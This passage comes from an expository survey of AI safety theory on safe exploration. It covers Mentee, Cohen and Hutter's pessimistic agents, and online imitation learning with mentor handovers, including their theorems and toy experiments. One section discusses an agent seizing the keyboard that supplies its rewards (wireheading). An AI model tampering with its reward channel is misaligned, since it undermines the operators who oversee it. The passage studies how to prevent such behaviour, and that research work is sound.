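Now suppose there is a second lever, which has a 1% chance per pull of permanently disabling the deadly one. A strongly optimal agent has to keep trying both for as long as both work. If it pulls them equally often, it has a roughly even chance of disabling the deadly lever before that lever kills it. Either outcome satisfies the theorem, but in the second the agent has made its surroundings safe and lost only the ability to kill itself with that lever. The theorem doesn't determine the odds, which depend on the environment and the order in which the agent tries things. The result could just as accurately be called "destroyed or permanently out of danger", though an agent with access to pens, vehicles and electricity is unlikely to end up permanently out of danger.

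### Leaving exploration to others

Cohen's conclusion in the forum post was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen thought a person or some other trusted entity should explore instead. Cohen called the result nothing too surprising and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted a citation for the claim that exploration is dangerous.

The paper tells how one of its authors, as a child, wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and was not crazy enough to test it, which in the paper's terms meant giving up on asymptotic optimality. But it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous all his life.

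Children do have to explore, however, and the paper ends by describing how they manage it. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of irreparable harm, such as a broken neck, while still allowing lesser injuries, such as a broken arm. By the time this protection ends, the child should have accurate enough beliefs to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. One forum reader made the comparison with toddlers, who would investigate electrical sockets, moving vehicles and poisonous plants if nobody stopped them, but who learn enough under supervision to become capable adults.

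The theorem also applies to an agent that delegates to a mentor, because the two together follow a single policy. If this combined policy were strongly optimal, it would try everything too. A careful mentor makes the pair safer by leaving some things untried, so in some possible worlds the pair never reaches a heaven, a loss that Cohen and colleagues accept.

Shah agreed that an agent can avoid all violations during exploration only if it has a mentor who already avoids them, but thought that some exploration can be safe without one. An agent with a good model of its world can explore where it is unsure of the outcome but confident that no permanent harm will follow. Shah does this when trying a new dish, not knowing whether it will taste good but quite sure that it isn't poisonous. This is compatible with the theorem, because an agent that explores only in this way never tries a mushroom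 that might be poisonous, and so is not asymptotically optimal. Its model must also be right about which outcomes are permanent, and it cannot safely learn this by trial and error. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, still hold that in general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety without some form of outside guidance.

A reader asked Cohen how to find a guarantee that is weaker than asymptotic optimality but still worth proving, without falling back on maximizing expected utility. The reader suggested comparing the agent with the best performer in a class of algorithms that excludes "just pick the absolute best answer", or considering only strategies too simple to encode that answer. The reader could not make either idea work, because obvious classes, such as polynomial-time algorithms, include some that hit on the best answer by luck. Cohen did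 not think there was a good general answer, and offered only one candidate, a theorem from the same paper that compares the agent's performance with its mentor's.

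## 2020: Mentee, an agent whose mentor explores for it

The theorem Cohen pointed to concerns Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed in place of the asymptotically optimal ones. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose the action. Mentee's operators have to trust the mentor not to cause the kind of harm they fear from reckless exploration. The mentor should be a pilot if the task is flying, or a surgeon if the task is surgery. An AI agent that people already trust could also be the mentor. The mentor does not have to be good at earning reward.

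### Beliefs about the world and about the mentor

Like Inq, Mentee uses all the computable environments as its world-models. It also has a list of policies the mentor might be following, each with a prior probability. It updates the probabilities of the world-models after every step, but updates those of the mentor policies only after steps in which the mentor acted. The guarantees assume that the true environment is among the world-models and that the mentor's true policy is on the list.

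Let $w(\nu,\pi\mid h)$ be the probability Mentee gives, after history $h$, to the environment being $\nu$ and the mentor's policy being $\pi$. If the mentor then acts for a few steps and the result is $h'$, Mentee's information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}\sum_{\pi} w(\nu,\pi\mid hh')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu,\pi\mid hh')}{w(\nu,\pi\mid h)} .$$

This is the measure Inq uses, extended to cover beliefs about the mentor. Mentee can therefore learn from the mentor's choice as well as from the consequences. If Mentee thinks it equally likely that the mentor always turns left or always turns right, watching one turn gives it 1 bit of information, even if it already knows where both roads lead.

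To show how the gain shrinks with experience, Cohen and colleagues use a slot machine whose probability of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first pull has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. After ten pulls, half of them successful, the next has an expected gain of 0.06 bits, and after a hundred it is 0.007 bits. The gain after $n$ pulls is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the total expected gain over endless pulls is infinite. Mentee's total is finite because its lists are countable and its priors have finite entropy.

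### When Mentee hands over

An earlier agent had a simpler rule. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an agent that works in separate episodes lets a human mentor take over for a whole episode with probability $\min\{1,\eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$, where IG is the information it expects to gain and $\eta$ is a constant. Mentee has no episodes to fix the length of a handover, so it has to consider every length. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m(h)$ be the information it expects if the mentor acts for the next $m$ steps. At each step, Mentee hands over with probability

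$$\beta(h_{<t})=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m(h_{<t-k})\Big\}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of a spell with the mentor, and $k$ is the number of steps since the spell would have begun. Dividing by $m$ turns the expected information into bits per step.

Spells of length $m$ contribute at most $1/(m(m+1))$, so the total cannot exceed 1. This limit is 1/2 for single steps, 1/6 for two-step spells and 1/110 for ten-step spells. If Mentee has for some time expected $v$ bits per step from spells of every length, the total is about $\eta v$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and half a bit per step, Mentee hands over to its mentor about 5% of the time.

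Mentee sums over lengths because it may need to watch the mentor for several steps before it learns anything. Suppose the mentor knows a ten-step path to a source of reward, and Mentee expects to learn nothing from the first nine steps. Then only the terms with $m \ge 10$ give Mentee a reason to hand control to the mentor.

Because of the sum over $k$, an estimate counts at every step of the period it covers. If Mentee expected to learn a lot from ten steps with the mentor, that estimate still counts at the second step, the third and so on, regardless of what has happened since. Mentee therefore has some chance of letting the mentor act ten times in a row. This matters because, as Cohen and colleagues explained when they designed Inq, the proof could not use an exploration to bound the errors in an agent's beliefs if the agent had no chance of completing it.

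Inq works out which plan would teach it the most, whereas Mentee works out what it would learn from the mentor's likely actions. An unexplored cave therefore gives Inq a reason to go in, but it has no effect on Mentee's rule once Mentee has learned that the mentor never enters.

### Two guarantees

Cohen and colleagues assume a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting. Writing $\pi^M$ for Mentee's policy, handovers included, and $\pi^h$ for the mentor's, they prove that with probability 1

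$$\beta(h_{<t})\to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big]\ge 0 .$$

So Mentee asks less and less often, and its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's. Either result alone would be trivial, since an agent could get the first by never asking and the second by always asking. But an agent that always asks takes up the mentor's time forever and can never do better than the mentor. Cohen and colleagues present Mentee as proof that an agent can achieve both results in general environments.

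Like asymptotic optimality, the comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current position, so the guarantee still holds if Mentee enters a trap. Mentee may therefore do worse than the mentor would have done if left in charge from the beginning. Kosoy's bound for finite environments includes this loss.

### Why Mentee runs out of questions

As with Inq, the entropy of the prior limits how much Mentee can expect to learn. For Mentee, this is the entropy over world-models plus the entropy over mentor policies. With 1,000 equally likely world-models and 16 equally likely mentor policies, the total is about 14 bits.

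Suppose that at some moment Mentee expects to gain half a bit from a single step with the mentor, and that $\eta = 0.1$. The single-step term alone makes Mentee hand control to the mentor with probability 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.025, so its expected gain at that moment is at least 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125 bits. Under Mentee's own beliefs, at most about 1,100 such moments can occur on average before the 14 bits are used up.

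The argument for longer spells is the same as for Inq's expeditions. Every term in the sum therefore goes to zero, and so does the handover probability.

The expected information from following the mentor for any fixed length of time must then also go to zero, so Mentee's predictions about the mentor become accurate. This follows because the squared error in the probability Mentee gives to any outcome is at most the expected information divided by the probability it gives to the truth, which with probability 1 stays above some positive number. Mentee's predictions about its own policy also become accurate, as they do for any Bayesian agent.

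The second guarantee follows because Mentee chooses the policy it estimates to be best, so it never chooses one it estimates to be worse than the mentor's. If its estimates of the two policies' values are each within 0.01 of the truth, the policy it chooses can be at most 0.02 worse than the mentor's.

Neither theorem gives a rate. For example, a handover probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ goes to zero, but it produces about 2,000 handovers in the first million steps, and the total keeps growing. Ebtekar and Cohen later obtained a rate with a much simpler rule. Their agent ignores information gain and starts a spell of mentor exploration with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$. The number of steps at which it falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps.

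However, an agent that explores on a preset timetable can miss rare events and still satisfy a bound on the number of bad steps. Mentee's guarantee also covers rare events, for the same reason that Inq's does.

### A grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, were at least five moves from the start. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents started without this information and gave each cell equal chances of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99.

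Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose at random among some fixed set of directions. Each cell has 15 possible sets, so there are $15^{100}$ possible mentors, but Mentee could learn about each cell separately, which kept the computation manageable.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage points). BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's weakness was that the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to return. The reported results use a single random seed, but other seeds gave similar results. Elliot Catt, one of the paper's authors, did most of the work on the experiment, according to his *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022).

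The 2020 theorem doesn't give a time for an agent's destruction, and the experiment adds that the danger came early in this grid. An agent that enters ten unknown cells without regard to traps has only an 11% chance of avoiding them all. But the penalty per step in a trap is 40 times the average reward per step from a dispenser, so the ranking mostly reflects how often each agent got trapped. Twenty runs are also few for judging safety, since even 20 without an accident would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

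The mentor was not hard to beat, because it moved at random. The result still shows that an agent can make good use of safe states found by a mentor with no skill at the task. The experiment does not show whether the information-gain rule helped, because Cohen and colleagues did not compare Mentee with an agent that called the same mentor at random in 6.7% of steps.

The grid was also an easy test of how Mentee behaves when the mentor is not in control, because Mentee's prior discouraged it from taking risks by itself, which a different prior might not do. With no other clue to what a cell contained, Mentee gave it a 25% chance of being a trap with a reward of −30 per step, and the same chance of being a dispenser with a reward of 0.75. At those odds, an agent that maximizes expected reward has good reason to stay on familiar cells.

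### The risk that remains

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". Only the exploration is safe; when Mentee acts for itself, it may generalize badly from what it has seen and enter a trap because it expects a reward there.

Suppose the lever that leads to either Heaven or Hell in fact leads to Hell, and the safe alternative is worth 1/2. The mentor knows where the lever leads, but Mentee's prior gives Heaven a probability of 60%. Mentee watches the mentor leave the lever alone for a thousand steps. Because it treats the environment and the mentor's policy as independent, it learns only that this mentor doesn't pull levers, and it still gives Heaven a probability of 60%. When it first acts without the mentor, it pulls the lever, because the expected value of 0.6 exceeds the 0.5 from the safe alternative. Kosoy's agent would have taken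 the mentor's restraint as evidence of danger, because each of its hypotheses describes an environment together with a mentor who avoids the traps in it.

Mentee is also unlikely to ask for help just before pulling. It hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn from the mentor, and by now it can predict the mentor almost perfectly. The risk of Mentee's own plan doesn't affect whether it hands over control.

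Accurate beliefs would not remove the problem either. A Bayes-optimal policy takes account of what it may learn, so Mentee sometimes experiments even on steps meant for exploitation. In the earlier example of the button that might start giving reward at some unknown step, pressing once at the start was worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. Suppose the press also has a 5% chance of killing the agent, taken from the cases in which the button does not yet work. The press is still worth at least 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.565, so Mentee presses, because by dying it loses only the half unit of reward per step that it would otherwise have earned.

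Alternatively, the mentor could watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution when the mentor can recognize danger, since it hardly interferes with an otherwise successful agent. But a mentor may avoid some disastrous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to stumble upon, and may not recognize it when someone else begins it. Such a mentor would explore safely but be an unreliable supervisor for Mentee, which plans for itself and may come up with such a sequence. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore keeps the mentor but makes the agent, when acting alone, judge each plan by the worst outcome it still considers plausible.

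## 2020 and 2021: pessimistic agents and cautious imitators

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses its own uncertainty to decide what to avoid, because they assume that nobody can list everything an agent must never do in a complex world. Restricting the agent to actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state wouldn't help either, since the same state hardly ever comes up twice in such a world, and an action that was safe last year may be dangerous now.

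### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent's world-models include the true environment, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, as Mentee does. Before acting, it ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$. When the agent acts for itself, it follows the policy

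$$\pi^{\beta} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value across the world-models in the set, and the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The designer chooses $\beta$, and an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ is "95% pessimistic".

Mentee pulled the lever because it thought Heaven was 60% likely. For a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ facing the same lever, the set contains both the world where the lever leads to Heaven and the one where it leads to Hell. Pulling the lever then has a pessimistic value of 0 and the safe action has a value of 1/2, so the agent doesn't pull it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the set contains only the Heaven world, so the agent pulls the lever.

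The design reverses an idea of Peter Sunehag and Hutter, whose agent planned for the best case in a set of world-models to explore more. Pessimism suppresses exploration. In the earlier example of a button that may start giving reward at some unknown step, the world-model in which the button never works has probability 1/2, more than any other, so it is always in the set. In that model, every press loses a step's reward. The pessimistic agent therefore never presses the button, not even at step 0, when a Bayes-optimal agent would.

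Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for every conceivable disaster did more harm than good. Their agent uses $\beta$ to disregard the least likely worlds. Other methods had planned for the worst case within a margin of error around known dynamics, but to learn the dynamics of every state to within that margin, an agent would have to visit the failures it is supposed to avoid.

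### When the agent asks its mentor

Since pessimism stops the agent from exploring, the mentor has to do it. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It then compares three numbers:

- $X$, the value of the drawn mentor policy in the drawn world,
- $Y$, the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy,
- $Z$, a random positive number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

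The agent hands over to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. If the mentor might earn 0.9 and the agent can count on only 0.5, this happens with probability 0.4/2, or 20%. Since $Z$ is often greater than 1, the agent always has some chance of acting alone. This agent hands over when the mentor might earn more than it can safely earn itself, rather than when it expects to learn something, as Mentee does.

The agent also asks whenever $Y = 0$, which means that every policy leads to ruin in some world it considers plausible. To keep it from asking forever for this reason, the operators must make every actual reward exceed some small positive number, although the agent continues to regard zero rewards as possible.

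### Matching the mentor

Write $\theta_t$ for the probability of a query at step $t$ and $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy. If the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, then for any $\beta$ below 1, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big]\ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_t\to 0 .$$

These are Mentee's two guarantees. They too measure performance from the agent's present position and give no rate.

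A pessimistic agent eventually stops underrating the policy it actually follows, because a world-model that keeps making wrong predictions about that policy loses probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that all the models in the agent's set, even though the set keeps changing, end up predicting the policy's results correctly. The agent's worst-case estimate of the policy's value then matches the true value.

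To see why the agent matches the mentor, suppose that the mentor's value kept exceeding the agent's by 0.1. With a probability that does not shrink to zero, the agent would sample the true world and the true mentor, find that the mentor's value was higher, and hand control to the mentor. For any number of steps, it would infinitely often hand over control for that many steps in a row, so its models would learn to predict those steps correctly. If the mentor's advantage came from rewards within that stretch, copying the mentor would have the higher pessimistic value, and the agent would do it. The advantage would therefore have to come from rewards after the stretch, however long the stretch was. But with a discount factor of 0.9, everything more than 44 steps away is worth at most 0.01, which is too little to account for an advantage of 0.1.

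### Why the agent respects precedent

The agent's main attraction is Cohen and Hutter's theorem that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make a given event $E$ happen for the first time. An event here is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the agent's history, up to and including the latest action, belongs to the set. One example is "the red button has just gone down."

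1. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that behaves exactly like it until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards.
2. Suppose the agent's world-models include everything that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory, and that a program can check for $E$ within slightly tighter limits. Then $\mu_E$ is one of the world-models. Let $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$ be its prior probability relative to that of the truth.
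3. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so no observation can change this ratio.
4. As long as the probability of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, it belongs to the set, since the models without it would hold less than $\beta$.
5. Any policy that causes $E$ with its next action then has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive one, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks the mentor.

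So the agent can break the precedent only if the probability of $\mu_E$ falls to $1-\beta$ or below, which requires the probability of the truth to fall to $(1-\beta)/c_E$. Misleading observations can lower the truth's probability, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. This is because the reciprocal of the truth's probability behaves like a share price in a fair market, which neither rises nor falls on average. If the price had a greater than $1/c$ chance of reaching $c$ times its starting level, a trader could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that level.

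Putting these together gives

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The proof mirrors the Try Everything Lemma, in which an untried action might lead to heaven. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try the action because it must succeed in the world where that is true. A pessimistic agent doesn't try it, because it guards against the world where the same action leads to hell.

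The designers need only be confident that a short enough computation could recognize $E$, which is a much weaker requirement than writing $E$ down or defining every catastrophe in advance. One corollary is that, with high probability, the agent never takes an action that the mentor would be certain not to take, provided a program can check this with little enough computation. Another is that the agent has nothing to gain by planning to cause $E$ later as a step towards some other goal, because its pessimistic value is 0 once $E$ happens.

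### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the truth starts with a probability of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. A 99% pessimistic agent sounds cautious, but the formula then gives a lower bound of −999, which is no guarantee at all. The world that punishes $E$ has a starting probability of only one in 100,000, so the agent may well leave it out of the set. To limit the chance of failure to 1%, the designer needs

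$$1-\beta = 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7},$$

or $\beta = 0.9999999$.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent assigns the truth a much higher probability by the time it starts acting. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough. However, the mentor's demonstrations cannot raise $c_E$, because a mentor who never causes $E$ produces no evidence for or against $\mu_E$. If the prior favours short programs, $c_E$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe the event. At 10 bits it is about 0.001, and at 40 bits about $10^{-12}$.

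The theorem therefore requires the event $E$ to be fixed before $\beta$ is chosen. By the same proof, one setting of $\beta$ protects against every event with at least a given $c_E$, since they all depend on how far the truth's probability falls. But no setting below 1 protects against every event, and the ones people fear most may be complicated. For example, the agent avoids actions that complete $E$ immediately, so to cover harm that unfolds slowly, $E could be "taking an action that will probably cause a disaster next year". Recognizing that event may require a simulation of the world, which lowers $c_E$ or puts the event outside the permitted class.

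The protection also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor presses the red button once and rewards continue, this rules out the world-model in which that press ends all reward, and the bound no longer applies to that event. The proof fails if the true environment is not among the world-models. The probability of the model closest to the truth may then approach zero, and so may the probability of its counterpart in which the event ends all reward.

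Greater pessimism can make the agent ask the mentor for help unnecessarily. For example, "step 1,000 has arrived" is a simple and unprecedented event, and every action at step 1,000 causes it. A very pessimistic agent may keep in its set a world in which all reward ends at that step. When the step comes, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent asks the mentor. Rewards then continue, which rules out that world, but another with a later date may take its place. The agent asks for this reason only finitely many times, but the theorem gives no limit on that number.

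In the forum post announcing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen admitted that it might not be very useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe, and that it might never become much better than a human. Shah commented that it was unclear whether any method that ignores what people value could both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah still thought the underlying idea was underrated, because AI systems that did nothing drastic in unfamiliar situations would not cause an existential catastrophe.

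There is no practical way to run the agent in a rich world either. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm approximates the ideal policy by working through every possible future up to the horizon and taking a minimum over world-models at each step. With two actions, two observations, three rewards and a horizon of 44 steps, there are about $3 \times 10^{47}$ futures. Cohen suggested an approximation in which an adversary looks at each plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the plan turn out badly. Nobody has shown that the safety theorem would still hold with this approximation.

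### A mentor who tosses a coin

The agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, though Cohen and Hutter wondered whether it would. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor's value is always 0.75. The agent's own policy is deterministic, so suppose it alternated between the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value just before each tails would be about 0.737, because the smaller reward comes first and counts for more. The guarantee of matching the mentor rules out a recurring shortfall, so the agent must choose heads more than half the time, whatever $\beta$ is.

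In this case the difference is welcome, since heads gives more reward, but a patient observer could detect it. Suppose the observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would become 99% sure of a bias at most about 1% of the time. If the pessimistic agent makes the choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually.

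This doesn't contradict the theorem, even though "the observer has just become 99% sure" is itself a simple event without precedent, because the theorem exempts actions chosen by the mentor. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the agent's chance of causing the event below 1%, then the mentor must cause it in at least 99% of cases. The agent's earlier choices bring the tally to within one heads of convincing the observer, and the mentor's coin then lands heads.

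A weakness in the guarantee is that a mentor who would almost never cause a disaster when in charge throughout may cause one with an ordinary action once the agent has brought the situation close to disaster. Kosoy's critics had the same worry about a mentor who takes over halfway through someone else's plan.

### What the agent might do better than people

No theorem shows how far the agent can surpass a human mentor. The only stronger performance guarantee known for general environments was asymptotic optimality, which rules out safe behaviour. As a rule of thumb, Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, because a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any regularity that its observations make more than 99% certain. They hesitantly answer "very often". But the safety bound in the example above required $\beta = 0.9999999$,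 and far fewer overlooked patterns would be that certain.

They also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from wireheading, which means seizing control of its own reward. Suppose that operators in Oxford type in the rewards. Everything the agent has seen fits both a world-model in which the reward measures how satisfied the operators are and one in which the reward is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard.

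For example, an agent might assign 95% probability to the model in which only the keyboard matters and 5% to the one in which satisfaction matters. Honest work is worth 0.8 in both models, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A Bayes-optimal agent values the seizure at 0.95, so it seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ has both models in its set, so it values the seizure at 0 and keeps working. This result requires much less pessimism than the precedent theorem, but it assumes that the benign model exists and keeps enough probability. Cohen and Hutter do not consider the matter settled, and say that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

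### An imitator that underestimates its mentor

A pessimistic agent still pursues reward, which can lead it to act in ways its mentor would not. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same caution to a system that has no reward and only tries to imitate its mentor, whom they call the demonstrator.

Earlier theory of imitation covered only environments that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. A program that answers clients' emails can't restart its relationships with those clients. Without restarts, one early mistake can lead to situations the mentor never faced, where past demonstrations are a poor guide. The new imitator therefore has no separate training phase and can always ask the mentor what to do, though it asks less and less often.

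Like Mentee, the imitator has a list of possible mentor policies and learns about them only when the mentor acts. It takes a policy seriously if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the policies ranked above it. This leaves at most $1/\alpha$ policies. With $\Pi^{\alpha}_t$ for that set, the imitator takes action $a$ by itself with probability

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi^{\alpha}_t}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}),$$

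and uses whatever probability is left over, $\theta_t$, to ask the mentor.

Suppose two policies remain. One goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and the other goes left with 0.4 and right with 0.6. The imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. It would never ask if the two policies agreed, and it would always ask if each were certain of a different action.

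If the mentor's true policy is in the set, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the mentor's. Including the steps on which the mentor acts, the total probability of the action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times what it would be with the mentor in charge. In the example, if the mentor goes right with probability 0.3, the total probability of going right is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, exactly 1.3 times the mentor's.

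### Restaurants for fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who has three regular clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. The agent chooses by intuition, saying yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three possible probabilities for each of the four choices for each client, there are $3^{12}$, or about half a million, possible policies. A client quits after getting strong evidence that the mix of restaurants is wrong, and a client who always wants a star quits the first time a restaurant doesn't have one.

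With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client ever quit. Clients want a restaurant on three steps in eight, so it consulted the travel agent on roughly 4% of their requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the policies still under consideration gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator made that recommendation by itself with probability 0.11.

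The example suits the method because the true policy is on the list and each observation gives information about a few simple numbers. Still, it shows that an agent can be extremely cautious without constantly asking questions.

### How many questions, and how many disasters

Let $w$ be the prior probability of the mentor's true policy and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, by the same fair-market argument as before. They also bound the queries:

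$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\; s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The probability of asking has to decline, though the total number of queries may still be infinite. The cube comes from two sources. The paper proves a new theorem about Bayesian prediction that limits the expected sum of the squared disagreements among the top-ranked models on the data the learner sees. The imitator sees what the mentor would do only when it asks, with probability $\theta_t$, which adds a third factor.

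These were the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments, but they are enormous. With two actions, ten equally likely mentor policies and $\alpha = 0.001$, which gives a 1% chance of losing the true policy, $s$ is about $5\times10^{11}$. The bound on the expected number of queries in $t$ steps is $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$, which is less than $t$ only after about 500 billion steps. For the travel agent, if all the policies start out equally likely, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, compared with the 487 queries the imitator actually made. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, doubling the number of equally likely policies multiplies the bound by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved.

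Their main result concerns events that the mentor would rarely cause. It assumes that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let $B$ be a bad event within the first $t$ steps that would have probability $p$ if the mentor acted throughout. The probability that $B$ happens with the imitator in charge, while the true policy remains in its set, is at most

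$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,p}\;-\;3\log\log\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}} .$$

Such a bound is desirable because people keep truly devastating outcomes extremely unlikely, so a rare outcome may be rare because it is terrible. An increase in probability from 1% to 2% is usually bearable, but an increase from one in a billion to 1% may not be. Earlier results on imitation assumed a limit on how bad any outcome could be.

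The formula goes to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of the number of zeros in $p$. The proof multiplies the factors $1+\theta_t$ along the imitator's history. If the imitator asked with probability 0.1 at each of 100 steps, a rare event could become at most $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, times as likely, so the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster would stay below one in 70,000. But the limit on queries holds only on average, so the bound has to allow for the possibility that the imitator remains uncertain for a long time in the unlikely histories that end in disaster.

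This bound is therefore hard to use as a safety margin. With the ten policies above and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1% only if the mentor's probability is less than about $10^{-1{,}600{,}000}$. Each step at most doubles an event's probability, which gives a simpler and better bound here: it falls below 1% if the mentor's probability is less than about $10^{-303}$. In both cases, the designer must add the chance, up to $\alpha/w$, that the true policy drops out of the set. Reducing that chance from 1% to one in a billion requires making $\alpha$ ten million times smaller, which multiplies the bound on queries by $10^{21}$.

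Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses in their approach. First, the mentor's true policy must be on the list, although a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly. They think a good enough approximation would plausibly suffice, but do not prove this. Second, the designer must guess $w$ to choose $\alpha$.

### Traps that the mentor enters one time in a billion

Cohen announced the imitator in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning already used the same method of asking for help when plausible models disagree. Cohen then objected to Kosoy's agent, asking whether anything limits the probability that it falls into a trap if the mentor has a one-in-a-billion probability of falling into that trap.

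Kosoy agreed that nothing in the published theorem rules out the agent repeating an unsafe action that the mentor takes only rarely, as in the earlier example of the careless mentor. The theorem assumes that the mentor never takes an unsafe action. The imitator takes such an action only about as often as the mentor would. If the mentor's chance of taking it is one in a billion per step, the imitator's chance of taking it within a million steps is about 0.1%. The pessimistic agent lies between the two, because it probably waits until the mentor has taken the action.

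Kosoy thought the theorem would extend easily to a mentor with a small probability of unsafe actions, as long as this was far below the mentor's probability of choosing an optimal action. Cohen wanted a stronger guarantee that would limit how much likelier the agent is than the mentor to do something unsafe, even if the programmers knew nothing about the mentor's error rates. The imitator's $\alpha$ depends only on a guess about the prior probability of the truth, not on guesses about countless separate traps. According to Kosoy, the two designs differ because an imitator only has to copy the mentor, while Kosoy's agent needs stronger assumptions to achieve nearly optimal results that the mentor does not achieve.

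Faithful imitation also limits performance, since the imitator does about as well as its mentor and no better. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a later forum post, nevertheless argues that faithful imitation would solve the alignment problem. According to the post, the difficulty is making the system keep acting as the person it imitates would in new circumstances and over long periods.

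### Models that wait for the right moment

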